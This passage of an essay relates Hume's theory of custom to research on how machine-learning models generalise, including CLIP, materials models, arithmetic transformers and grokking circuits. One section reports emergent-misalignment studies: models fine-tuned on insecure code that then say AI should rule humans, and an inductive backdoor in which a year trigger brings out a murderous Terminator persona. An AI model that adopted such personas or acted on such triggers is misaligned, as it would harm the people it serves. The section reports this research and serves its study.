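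Real agents often do well on most goals and fail completely on a few, which breaks the condition that regret be low on every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues still recovered an accurate model from such agents. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) then proved that low *average* regret is enough, even for agents that sometimes choose at random. But under this weaker condition, longer goals are no longer guaranteed to remove all the error. With an average regret of 2%, Nayebi's bound on the average error in the recovered probabilities stays above 0.02, however long the goals are. Nayebi also extended the approach to agents that see only part of their environment, and showed that they must remember any differences in the past that affect the predictions their tasks test. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that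 aren't told which environment they are in, so anything they know about it must be in their memory of what has happened so far.

### How an agent could come to meet the bound

All these theorems assume an agent that already succeeds and derive what it must have learned, but they don't explain how it could have learned it. The town's weather records show why this gap is serious. On 27% of days there was rain and wet ground, on 3% rain and dry ground, on 7% wet ground without rain, and on 63% neither. A model in which rain causes wet ground reproduces these figures exactly, but so does one in which wet ground causes rain. The two models give different predictions for what will happen if someone wets the ground with a hose, and even centuries of further records of the same kind would not show which model is right.

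Richens and Everitt conclude that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't make the model learnable. If the training data don't determine the direction of cause and effect, no training method can be *guaranteed* to produce an agent that copes with every shift. The agent needs another source of causal information, such as its own experiments, data from settings where something has changed, or an inductive bias that happens to be right. Fokoué goes further and argues that language models, which learn from recorded text, provably cannot learn anything beyond correlations. This overstates the result, which concerns records of a system that nobody has interfered with. Much text describes what happened when people did interfere, as in drug trials and repair manuals. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model makes good use of those reports.

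The theorems also leave open how the agent computes its decisions. Suppose the walker has memorised the best footwear for $q = 0$, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, for every pair of shifts we ask her about. For any other value of $q$, she copies the nearest entry. Her regret is never more than about 0.01, so the theorem applies to her, and we can read the causal model off her choices. Yet she relies on similarity-based expectation throughout. Richens and Everitt say that an agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. This is true of her table, but it describes what someone could work out from the answers, not how the agent produced them. Richens and colleagues likewise say their proof shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

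The memorising walker could do this only because she had already met shifts close to every one we tried. If an agent had met only a few of these shifts and still kept its regret low on all the rest, its success would be much harder to explain by similarity to past cases. So a test of the thesis about learned models has to report both how well the agent performs and which shifts occurred in training.

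### Necessity or regularity under intervention

A causal model contains more than Hume's constant conjunction, since it can imply that the sun will rise even if someone silences the cock that crows before dawn. But this is still a claim about what happens after an intervention, and a learner can get it right without finding the necessary connections that Hume couldn't see. The theorems recover probabilities of the form $P(\text{wet} \mid do(\text{rain}))$, which would be the same whether rain necessitates wet ground or is merely always followed by it at that rate.

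One can often restate claims about interventions as claims about which things occur together. Richens and Everitt mention a standard way to do this, which pairs each original variable with a new one that records whether anyone has set the original and to what value. Intervening then amounts to conditioning on the new variable. Nayebi cites recent philosophical work by Herrmann and colleagues that pursues a similar reduction. A follower of Hume could therefore accept everything in a causal model as a summary of regularities, as long as these include what happens when people interfere. This is harder for interventions that nobody will ever perform, such as changing the tilt of the earth, because there are no instances to summarize. For those cases, the dispute between Armstrong and Lewis over what makes a law true arises again.

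Even experiments on groups can't always settle what *would* have happened in a single case. Suppose that half of all patients recover if they take a drug and half recover if they don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and harm the other half. A patient who took it and recovered would have recovered without it on the first hypothesis but not on the second, yet every experiment on groups of patients gives the same result on both. Nayebi proves that an agent's success doesn't in general settle such questions, even if the agent is optimal on all the goals that the proof uses and the recovered probabilities are exact. So if necessity consists in facts about what would have happened to a particular patient, an agent can succeed without having learned them.

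Modularity also needs justification. When we apply the 90% figure from the town to the desert, we assume that rain will wet the ground there as it did in the town. This is the uniformity principle again, applied to mechanisms instead of surface patterns. It is often a safer assumption about mechanisms, because a change of climate alters many correlations and few mechanisms. But our only evidence that mechanisms tend to last is that they have lasted so far.

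## Whether success on new tests tracks closeness to the training data

Researchers can test whether a model relies on similarity to past cases only if they know what data it was trained on. Developers of commercial models rarely publish this, but some groups have trained models on public data and measured how close each test case is to it. If the models rely on similarity, their accuracy should fall as test cases get further from the training data, although a fall alone wouldn't prove that they do.

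### Photographs, sketches and CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from web images and their captions. It turns each image and caption into a list of numbers (an embedding), and training brings the embeddings of matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because nobody trained the model on that particular set of labels.

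CLIP recognises sketches far better than earlier models trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled images. Nearly all of those images are photographs, so sketches were far from the earlier models' training data. But CLIP was trained on images from the web, which has many sketches, so its success may come from similar sketches in its training data.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP's accuracy on new images tracks their closeness to its training data, using LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. They measured closeness by comparing embeddings, with a score of 1 for the closest possible match. About 3% of the test sketches had near duplicates in the collection. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when their nearest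 training image scored 0.38, and up to 69% when it scored close to 1.

That could happen without closeness being the cause, since sketches of common objects may be easier and also have more close matches. So they changed the training data:

1. They took about 200 million images that remained after removing duplicates from LAION, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test sketch, they found the closest ImageNet image.
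3. They removed every LAION image that was closer to the sketch than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the rest.

This removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Judging by the usual pattern, a model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14% on sketches. The nearest training image was now equally far away for both kinds of model, so its distance can't explain the gap of about 30 percentage points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that closely similar images contribute to CLIP's success but aren't the main factor.

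The pruning, however, matched the distance to the nearest image, not the number of fairly close ones. Afterward, about 8.9 million LAION images still scored more than 90% of the cutoff for removal, compared with about 131,000 ImageNet images. In the graded formula for Hume's custom, every similar case adds some force to the expectation. The result is therefore good evidence that CLIP doesn't just copy the closest case, but weaker evidence that it doesn't rely on many close cases at once.

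Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that when the earlier team pruned for all six of its test sets together, at least 6.4% of the remaining images (more than 11 million) were still renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. To remove the whole style, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, mainly by whether the picture kept fine textures such as fur, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set a threshold strict enough that about 98% of the images selected as photographs were correctly classified, which gave them 57 million photographs. They also removed misfiled images from the tests.

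| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most of the rendition tests, a model trained only on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on the same number of randomly chosen images. This ratio hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. The 2024 paper describes CLIP's apparent success outside its training distribution as an illusion, and presents this as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion.

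The two sets of results are compatible, though. In the first experiment, a model trained without the closest sketches of dogs could still learn from sketches of cats how lines represent edges, and from photographs what dogs look like. In the second, the model saw almost no drawings during training. Together, the experiments suggest that CLIP needs drawings in its training data, but that they don't have to closely resemble the test image. CLIP may be combining a familiar style with a familiar object, which the 2023 paper doesn't rule out. That would go beyond copying close cases, although both the style and the object would still come from the training data.

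The model also learned something about drawings from photographs alone, since it scored higher than guessing, which would get under 1%. Models that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But this is weak evidence against the thesis, because a photograph of a banana may well be the closest training case to a painting of one.

Both experiments measured closeness with a learned representation. The first team used another CLIP model's embeddings, and the second built its classifiers on CLIP. Fixing the measure before retraining prevents choosing one afterwards to fit the results, but if CLIP's embeddings already place a drawn dog near a photographed one, "close" partly reflects the ability being tested. The first team checked its measure against a larger CLIP model and found rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.93 (1 would mean the same order). This suggests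 that the measure depends little on which CLIP model is used, but both models could share the same errors.

### Compounds with a missing element

In materials science, a common way to create an OOD test is to leave out every compound that contains a certain element. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran over 700 such tests, in which they left out an element, a row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal symmetry. The models mainly predicted formation energy, the change in energy when a compound forms from its elements. The score was

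$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of the true values. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always answering $\bar y$.

In one database, a neural network scored above 0.95 on 85% of the tests that left every compound of one element out of the training data. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so on 68%. These models receive each element as a list of properties, such as how strongly its atoms attract electrons, and magnesium resembles other metals on those properties. Predicting the energies of magnesium compounds without having seen any is therefore a shorter extrapolation than it sounds. A language model that received the elements as words did worst on most of these tests.

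Li and colleagues plotted the compounds on a two-dimensional map of each model's representation. When magnesium was left out of training, 76% of its compounds still fell in regions that the training data covered well. When oxygen was left out, 87% of its compounds fell outside those regions. $R^2$ was close to 0 for these compounds, but above 0.9 for some of the oxygen compounds inside. An earlier group had trained large networks on simpler compounds and described their success on compounds of five or more elements as an emergent ability. On the map, 92% of those more complex compounds were inside the training region.

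This comparison risks circularity, because a network that predicts a compound's energy well may for that reason place it among familiar ones. The decision trees avoid this problem, since people chose their input properties before training. When the team left the entire fifth row of the periodic table out of training, 93% of the test compounds were still inside the region covered by the training data on those properties. Most of the successes were near training cases and the clear failures were far from them, which supports the thesis, although the map is rough and crowded regions don't always have low errors.

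More data often failed to help outside the region covered by the training data. For models trained without hydrogen compounds, increasing the training set from ten thousand structures to a million made the average error on those compounds about five times as large. The models increasingly overestimated the compounds' energies, apparently because they had fit the patterns of other compounds too closely.

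### How often a concept appears

Another group of studies counts training examples instead of measuring distances. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as types of fish or aircraft, appeared in five collections of captioned images. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. For a concept with $n$ examples, the trend was roughly

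$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\log_{10} n,$$

so each further gain of $b$ required ten times as many examples. The trend remained after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, which means that near duplicates don't explain it.

This fits Hume's remark that a habit gains force from each instance, but we can infer little from it about how the model computes its answers. Even a perfect reasoner would have to learn from examples that "tench" is the name of a fish, because names are arbitrary and don't follow from a rule.

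*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports the same trend for ImageNet's thousand classes, with some exceptions among the common ones. A model shown rare concepts more often recognised them better than a comparison model that had seen twice as many samples. This is some evidence that frequency itself matters, not just something correlated with it.

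New combinations are a better test of whether a model goes beyond its examples. For *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) collected images of objects that never appeared together in the pretraining data. They could accurately predict CLIP's performance on these images from how often each object appeared in that data on its own, and concluded that CLIP learns to separate objects and recombine them.

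But the frequency of the combination matters too. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) compares how often two concepts occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If cats are in 2% of captions and sofas in 1%, they would appear together by chance in 0.02%. If they actually appear together in 0.1%, the ratio is 5. Accuracy correlated strongly with this measure. This doesn't contradict Wiedemer's result, because none of the combinations tested there had occurred in training, so their co-occurrence couldn't vary. CLIP can apparently recombine objects, but does it less well when the pairing is unusual.

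How well recombination works also depends on the concept, because it succeeds only where a part contributes the same thing in each combination. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) points out that black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. But a scene before a game looks nothing like one before an exam, and models do much worse on concepts like "before".

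### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models sometimes generalise much further than anyone expected. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without saying so. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. It sometimes said that AI should rule over humans. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code in an educational setting had this effect.

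These questions look nothing like programming tasks, but the model's internal representations of the two may be more alike. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on 822 test prompts before fine-tuning and measured each prompt's distance from the average of the fine-tuning prompts. Prompts closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 without fine-tuning.

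This is the best direct evidence that similarity governs the effect, but the correlation makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts, because each point is an average over up to 20 prompts. The main result also uses whichever layer of the network gave the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same trend. Distance did not predict the effects of small changes. When Li, Dai and colleagues reworded a question or added random tokens (fragments of text), the harmfulness of the answers changed a lot, but the correlation with distance was between −0.23 and 0.07.

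Similarity to the training data depends on the task as well as the topic. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful responses for one topic and one kind of task, such as medical advice or summaries of sports texts. The harmful behavior spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic.

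Closeness of the data can't be the whole explanation, because the same data can spread by different amounts. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared $r_{in}$, how often a model showed the new behaviour in the area of its fine-tuning, with $r_{out}$, how often it did so elsewhere. Across model families and sizes, the two rates roughly followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{out}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(r_{in}),$$

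where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve. If $a=-1$ and $b=1$, for instance, a rate of 50% inside the area goes with 16% outside, and 84% inside goes with 50% outside. When they fine-tuned only the later layers, $b$ was lower for unsafe behaviour, so the models learned it just as well in the training area but showed it less elsewhere.

A popular explanation is that the link between bad code and bad behaviour comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. That text contains many kinds of character, and one who quietly hands over sabotaged code is likely to be unpleasant in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, describes a component inside GPT-4o that could steer the model towards misaligned answers. Among the pretraining documents, it responded most to quotations from morally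 questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues altered similar components in four open models. This made previously safe models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and restored nearly normal behaviour in models that fine-tuning had corrupted. Among a million web documents, they traced the components to stories about villains and domination.

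Li, Dai and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil character. When they just told models to be evil, the correlation between distance and the harmfulness of the answers averaged only −0.08, although it ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across models. They are probably right that the effect isn't uniform. But their measure uses a representation that the model had before fine-tuning, so it also depends on what the model learned in earlier training.

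Changing the pretraining data gives a more direct test, and the results are mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that changing how the pretraining text discussed AI didn't protect any of four models from becoming misaligned after fine-tuning. This suggests that stories about evil machines aren't needed, but the models could still have learned from stories about evil people. Askin and colleagues had more control because they trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two acceptable answers, one of which they labelled "misaligned". On the hardest task, raising that answer's share in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% increased its later spread to other topics from about 7% to 15%, but the same change made little difference on the easiest task.

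In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, citing the telegraph as a recent invention. They fine-tuned another model only on the kindly goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told this model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film.

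Links learned in pretraining seem to explain these cases best. A list of bird names implies nothing about telegraphs, but old books contain both. Hume's traveller at the river relied on the same kind of association. The *Terminator* case counts against the idea that a model copies its closest fine-tuning examples, but not against custom, because the pretraining data presumably covered both films. But such links are easy to find afterwards, which weakens this explanation. The researchers found the effect of insecure code by accident, and few people would have predicted it by asking which texts resemble bad code.

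### Tasks designed to be new

The most capable systems succeed on tasks designed to be unlike anything in the training data. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments, like video games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes them as "never-before-seen". According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each completed level is scored by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the system needed, then squaring the result. If the person took 10 actions and the system took 100, the system scores 1%.

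No AI system scored much above 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. A system would get that score if it finished every level using about 1.26 times as many actions as the human. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. The lower score is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

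If the environments were new to Astra, it can't have copied stored solutions to them. Random trial and error would have needed too many actions to score well, so Astra must have used what it observed in each environment to decide what to do next. But an environment can be new even if all its parts are familiar, such as keys that open doors or blocks that slide until they hit a wall. Later levels also resemble earlier ones, so a player can form habits during the test, and a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games. The result therefore rules out copying whole cases, but the model may still have recognised each part by its similarity to something in training.

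Unsolved mathematical problems are a stricter test in one respect, because no training document contains their solutions. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

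A model might build a new proof from familiar steps, choosing each one because it worked in a similar proof. But each step must also apply to the exact result of the one before, and copying the conclusion of the most similar known problem would not achieve this. A correct proof of a new result is therefore strong evidence against the simplest version of the thesis, and weaker evidence against a version in which similarity only suggests what to try next.

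If Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, the result is justified no matter how the model found it. It is also a necessary truth in Leibniz's sense. A model could therefore reach necessary truths by a process that relied partly on custom, as long as something else checked them.

Nobody outside OpenAI can test directly how much of this success depends on similarity. The CLIP researchers could find the nearest training images, remove them and retrain the model, because the collection was public and the model was small enough. OpenAI hasn't published the training data for GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't measure how far an ARC-AGI-3 environment or a proof is from the nearest training case, or see what the model would do without the nearest cases. Researchers have to use smaller models and choose the training examples themselves to run that kind of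 experiment.

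## Rules or remembered cases in arithmetic and symbolic tasks

Arithmetic suits tests of whether a model applies a rule or relies on remembered cases, because researchers know the correct rule, can list every possible problem and can choose which ones the model sees in training. They can leave a block of neighbouring problems out of training and see whether the model fails on those in the middle of the block. They can also test it on problems where a familiar association conflicts with the rule, or on problems longer than any in training.

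### A square of missing sums

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, trained GPT-2 to add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-2 is a small language model from 2019 that uses the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. When trained on a random 70% of the 10,000 possible sums, it got all the others right. They then held out the 441 sums in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60, which form a square in the table of all sums, and trained on the rest. The model still saw each of those numbers in training, paired with 79 others. It got the held-out sums near the edges of the square right and those in the middle wrong.

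The same kind of hole appeared in four other tasks, including base-9 addition and a word problem about chickens and rabbits. It appeared wherever the square was placed, and it remained even with 25 times as many sums. As the thesis predicts, a square half as wide left no hole, and accuracy fell as the squares grew.

But the model did more than copy the nearest case. One of the closest training sums to 40 + 50 is 39 + 50, and copying its answer would give 89 instead of 90. The model had apparently learned how the answer changes from one sum to the next, but only well enough to solve sums a few steps away from familiar ones. Hu and colleagues allow for this, because they use "case-based reasoning" to mean only that a model fails when the surrounding cases are missing.

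Hu and colleagues also trained a larger model, Llama-2, from scratch on base-9 addition, with a square of sums missing from the training data. It correctly answered 788 for 400 + 388, but gave 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400, and 501 for 400 + 401. They attribute these errors to reliance on close cases. But the training sums nearest to 400 + 400 have answers around 740, so the model didn't copy those, and it got the last two digits right. A better explanation may be that the model had never seen 4 and 4 together in the first column, although it had seen 4 and 3, because the missing square contained every sum in which both numbers start with 4.

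Pretraining changed the results. A Llama-2 model pretrained on ordinary text showed no clear hole after fine-tuning on base-9 addition. The hole came back when Hu and colleagues wrote the digits 0 to 8 as the letters A to I, so the model's success probably depended on its familiarity with digits. GPT-3.5, the strongest model they tried, did much better. They held out a square containing almost a fifth of the base-9 sums in their range, and its middle was about 150 steps from the nearest training sum. GPT-3.5 got 97.5% of the square right, compared with 99.98% after training on a random split.

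Hu and colleagues count the 2.5% shortfall in accuracy as evidence of case-based reasoning. It seems fairer to count the 97.5% accuracy as evidence against it, though GPT-3.5's pretraining data may have included base-9 sums. All these models are now several generations old, so the size of the gaps in their accuracy is mostly of historical interest.

### Writing out the steps

Hu and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to use a scratchpad, writing out each column of a sum before giving the answer. This changed which sums the model got wrong. It now answered 42 + 43 correctly but failed on 47 + 48, where the tens column is 4 + 4 plus a carried 1. The model had never seen the step 4 + 4 + 1 in training, because the units column never receives a carry and the missing square contained every sum with two 4s in the tens column.

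They conclude that the model only recites steps it has seen. Yet by their own definition, a model reasons by rule if it needs only a finite set of basic facts that a training set of reasonable size can cover. Column addition needs 200 such facts, so this model arguably does reason by rule and was missing a few of them. Still, it had learned something narrower than the school rule, because a child who knows that a carry means "add one" can work out 4 + 4 + 1 without having seen it.

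*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) extends this conclusion to chain-of-thought reasoning, where a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. It proposes that the model approximates steps it saw in training, so its success depends on how far a question differs from the training data. To test this, the researchers trained models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, then changed the task, the length or the format of the questions. They found that the reasoning was brittle under all three kinds of change.

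One reply is that a model trained only in a small artificial world has had little chance to learn anything more general. Llama-2's results differed with and without pretraining, which supports this reply, but the hole returned when letters replaced digits, which supports the paper. The experiment is good evidence that writing out steps doesn't by itself make a model's reasoning general, but much weaker evidence about models trained on many kinds of reasoning in many formats, such as the one that wrote the Lean-checked proofs of 2026.

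### Setting an association against the rule

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, borrowed a different test from psychology. Suppose green things are called "dax" and purple things "fep", whatever their shape. A learner sees a green diamond (dax) and a purple diamond (fep), then must name a green circle. The rule and similarity both give "dax", because the circle shares its colour with the dax and nothing with the fep.

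Adding a purple circle labelled "fep" to the training examples gives someone looking for a rule even better evidence that shape doesn't matter, because feps now come in both shapes. But it gives a learner that counts shared features conflicting evidence, because the green circle now matches the dax in colour and the new fep in shape. The fall in accuracy after the extra example therefore measures how much the learner relies on similarity.

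Dasgupta and colleagues applied this to film reviews, training a small network to classify them as positive or negative. When no training review contained the word "film", the network correctly classified 84% of the test reviews that did. When the word appeared in half of the training reviews with the opposite sentiment to those test reviews, accuracy fell to 30.1%, worse than chance. Similarly, deleting pictures of blond women from a collection of faces raised an image network's accuracy at recognising blond men as men from about 60% to 75%.

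Differences in how easy features are to learn could explain part of such a fall, but Dasgupta and colleagues still found a fall across six pairs of facial features after allowing for this. The networks' behaviour was also consistent with their training data. Every training review with the word "film" had the opposite sentiment, so a function that used the word fitted the examples perfectly. The test shows an inductive bias towards using every feature that has gone with a label so far.

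More recent work suggests that this bias depends heavily on how varied the training data are. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers from scratch to continue patterns of arbitrary words. For example, the right answer after "cup tree cup lamp shoe" is "lamp", because the pattern is ABA, but after "cup tree tree lamp shoe" it is "shoe", because the pattern is ABB.

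In some of the training data, half of the words appeared only in position A and the other half only in position B. A network could then recognise the pattern from the third word alone. If that word was one of the A words, the pattern was ABA. At test time, Li and Webb swapped the two sets of words, so this shortcut gave the wrong answer.

With a vocabulary of only 100 words and fully biased data, the networks failed the swapped test. With much larger vocabularies, they passed it at every level of bias, even though the test put words in positions they had never occupied in training. One likely reason is that remembering the usual positions of 10,000 words requires 10,000 associations, while checking whether the third word matches the first requires only one operation.

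Li and Webb also looked for that operation inside the networks. In the first layer, they found attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) that linked the third word to the earlier word that matched it. The output of these heads was similar for all ABA examples, whatever the words. To test whether this output affected the network's answers, Li and Webb subtracted the average activity for ABA from the network's internal activity at the third word and added the average for ABB. They then measured the flip rate, or how often the network switched to the answer the other pattern requires.

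| Training data | Flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| 50 words, two patterns | 0% |
| 100 words, two patterns | 5% |
| 100 words, ten patterns | 95% |
| 500 words or more, two patterns | close to 100% |

The networks with 50 or 100 words did well on ordinary test questions before they had this mechanism, which they developed only after much longer training. A plain network without attention heads also reached a flip rate of 100%, so the mechanism doesn't depend on the transformer's design.

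This is strong evidence that training can produce a rule that works against familiar associations, but success on the swapped test may not always depend on this mechanism. In the experiments with biased data, the flip rate fell from 98% with no bias to almost zero with full bias. If the rate also fell in the large-vocabulary networks, they must have passed the test in some way that this measurement doesn't detect. Every test word had also appeared in training, so the networks didn't have to handle a completely new word.

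### A network that adds by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known account of a rule inside a network. The researchers trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more. The network quickly memorised its training examples but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on these unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

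Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network does with two numbers $a$ and $b$:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle, represented by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$ for $a$, and likewise for $b$. It uses five circles, with $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It multiplies these values and combines the products to get the position of the sum: $$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$ It finds $\sin(w(a+b))$ in a similar way. This amounts to rotating by $a$ and then by $b$.
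3. For every possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 when $c$ is the right answer.
4. It adds up the results from the five circles and picks the $c$ with the highest total.

For example, 100 + 30 is 17 modulo 113. If all five circles count equally, the answer 17 scores 5 and the answer 18 scores about −2. One circle wouldn't be enough to single out the right answer, because on the circle with $k$ = 14, the answer 25 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. Across all five circles, the answer 25 scores only about 1.4.

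Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. The network therefore depends on an operation that works the same way for every pair of numbers, whether or not the pair was in training. This operation is the third kind of evidence against the thesis, a component that researchers can find and alter.

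Other networks have learned related methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that produces the answer as a picture. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a network trained on multiplication also uses only a few frequencies when the numbers are written as powers, because multiplying them then means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^6$, which is 1. Multiplication had earlier seemed to use every frequency at once because, according to the paper, researchers had analysed it in the wrong coordinates. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms.

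### Why the held-out pairs were a limited test

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on all the rest. Any held-out pair has four neighbours that differ from it by 1 in one of the numbers, and the chance that at least one of them was in training is

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76.$$

Copying such a neighbour's answer would always be wrong by 1, so the network's success refutes the simplest version of the thesis. But hardly any test pairs were far from the training data, so the test can't show whether the network would stay accurate on pairs that were. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a recent study that still used a random 30%/70% split.

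The test also contained no new numbers. The network treats each number as a separate symbol and learns its place on the circles from examples. If the training data had left out 57 altogether, the network would have had no examples from which to learn its place.

Hu and colleagues repeated this type of experiment with addition modulo 59, leaving out the square of pairs in which both numbers lie between 21 and 37, about 8% of the total. A random split with less training data had given 100% accuracy, but all five of their networks gave wrong answers in parts of the square.

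This doesn't show that Nanda's network relied on cases, because a network trained on different examples may learn a different method. We also can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the networks trained on data with holes had learned a rotation that was inaccurate in the square, or no rotation at all. The figures do show that whether a network learns a rule that works everywhere depends on where the examples are, not just on how many there are.

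### From a circuit to a prediction

Even if a researcher finds a rule-like circuit in a network, the network may not follow the rule. In an extreme example from *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), researchers trained networks on modular addition with so many wrong labels that one group got only 0.40% of answers right. The weights of these networks still formed waves that lined up roughly as the correct method requires. Idealised networks built from the alignment of these waves scored 95.8%, so the original networks contained most of a correct rule.

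*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used 270 small transformers to test whether a network's internal circuits predict how it behaves on unseen data. The networks had to accept strings of brackets such as "(())" and reject strings such as "(()". Two rules fit all the training data. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. The rules disagree on strings like "())(", which the researchers held out for testing.

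All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings. On the new ones, most followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. Another group accepted any string whose first bracket was an opening one. They can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, where it would have been right only about 75% of the time. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the networks picked up the rule early in training, then learned to suppress it on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. Studying such a network only on familiar strings could therefore miss the rule it will use on others.

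They then looked for attention heads that picked out the places where a string broke the nesting rule. Networks with heads that did this on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones, so internal structure did help to predict behaviour. But removing the heads gave the confusing result that some types worked against the nesting rule in the networks that followed it. The effect that removing a head had on ordinary strings was also only weakly related to its effect on the new ones.

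This weakens the usual argument from circuits, in which a researcher removes a component, sees the answers to familiar inputs change and concludes that the same component will control the answers to unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could predict behaviour well because they had hundreds of similar networks in which to check which internal patterns went with which behaviour. Someone studying a single large model doesn't have that comparison and would also need to test the circuit on the new kind of input.

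### Longer problems

Making a problem longer tests distance from the training cases more clearly than holding out random pairs does. Hu and colleagues found that the pretrained Llama-2, after fine-tuning on base-9 addition, got 91.9% of four-digit sums right, 74.1% of five-digit sums and 51.5% of six-digit sums.

Some decline is normal even for a system that follows a rule. If it gets each digit wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, then it gets a sum with $L$ digits right with probability

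$$(1-\epsilon)^L.$$

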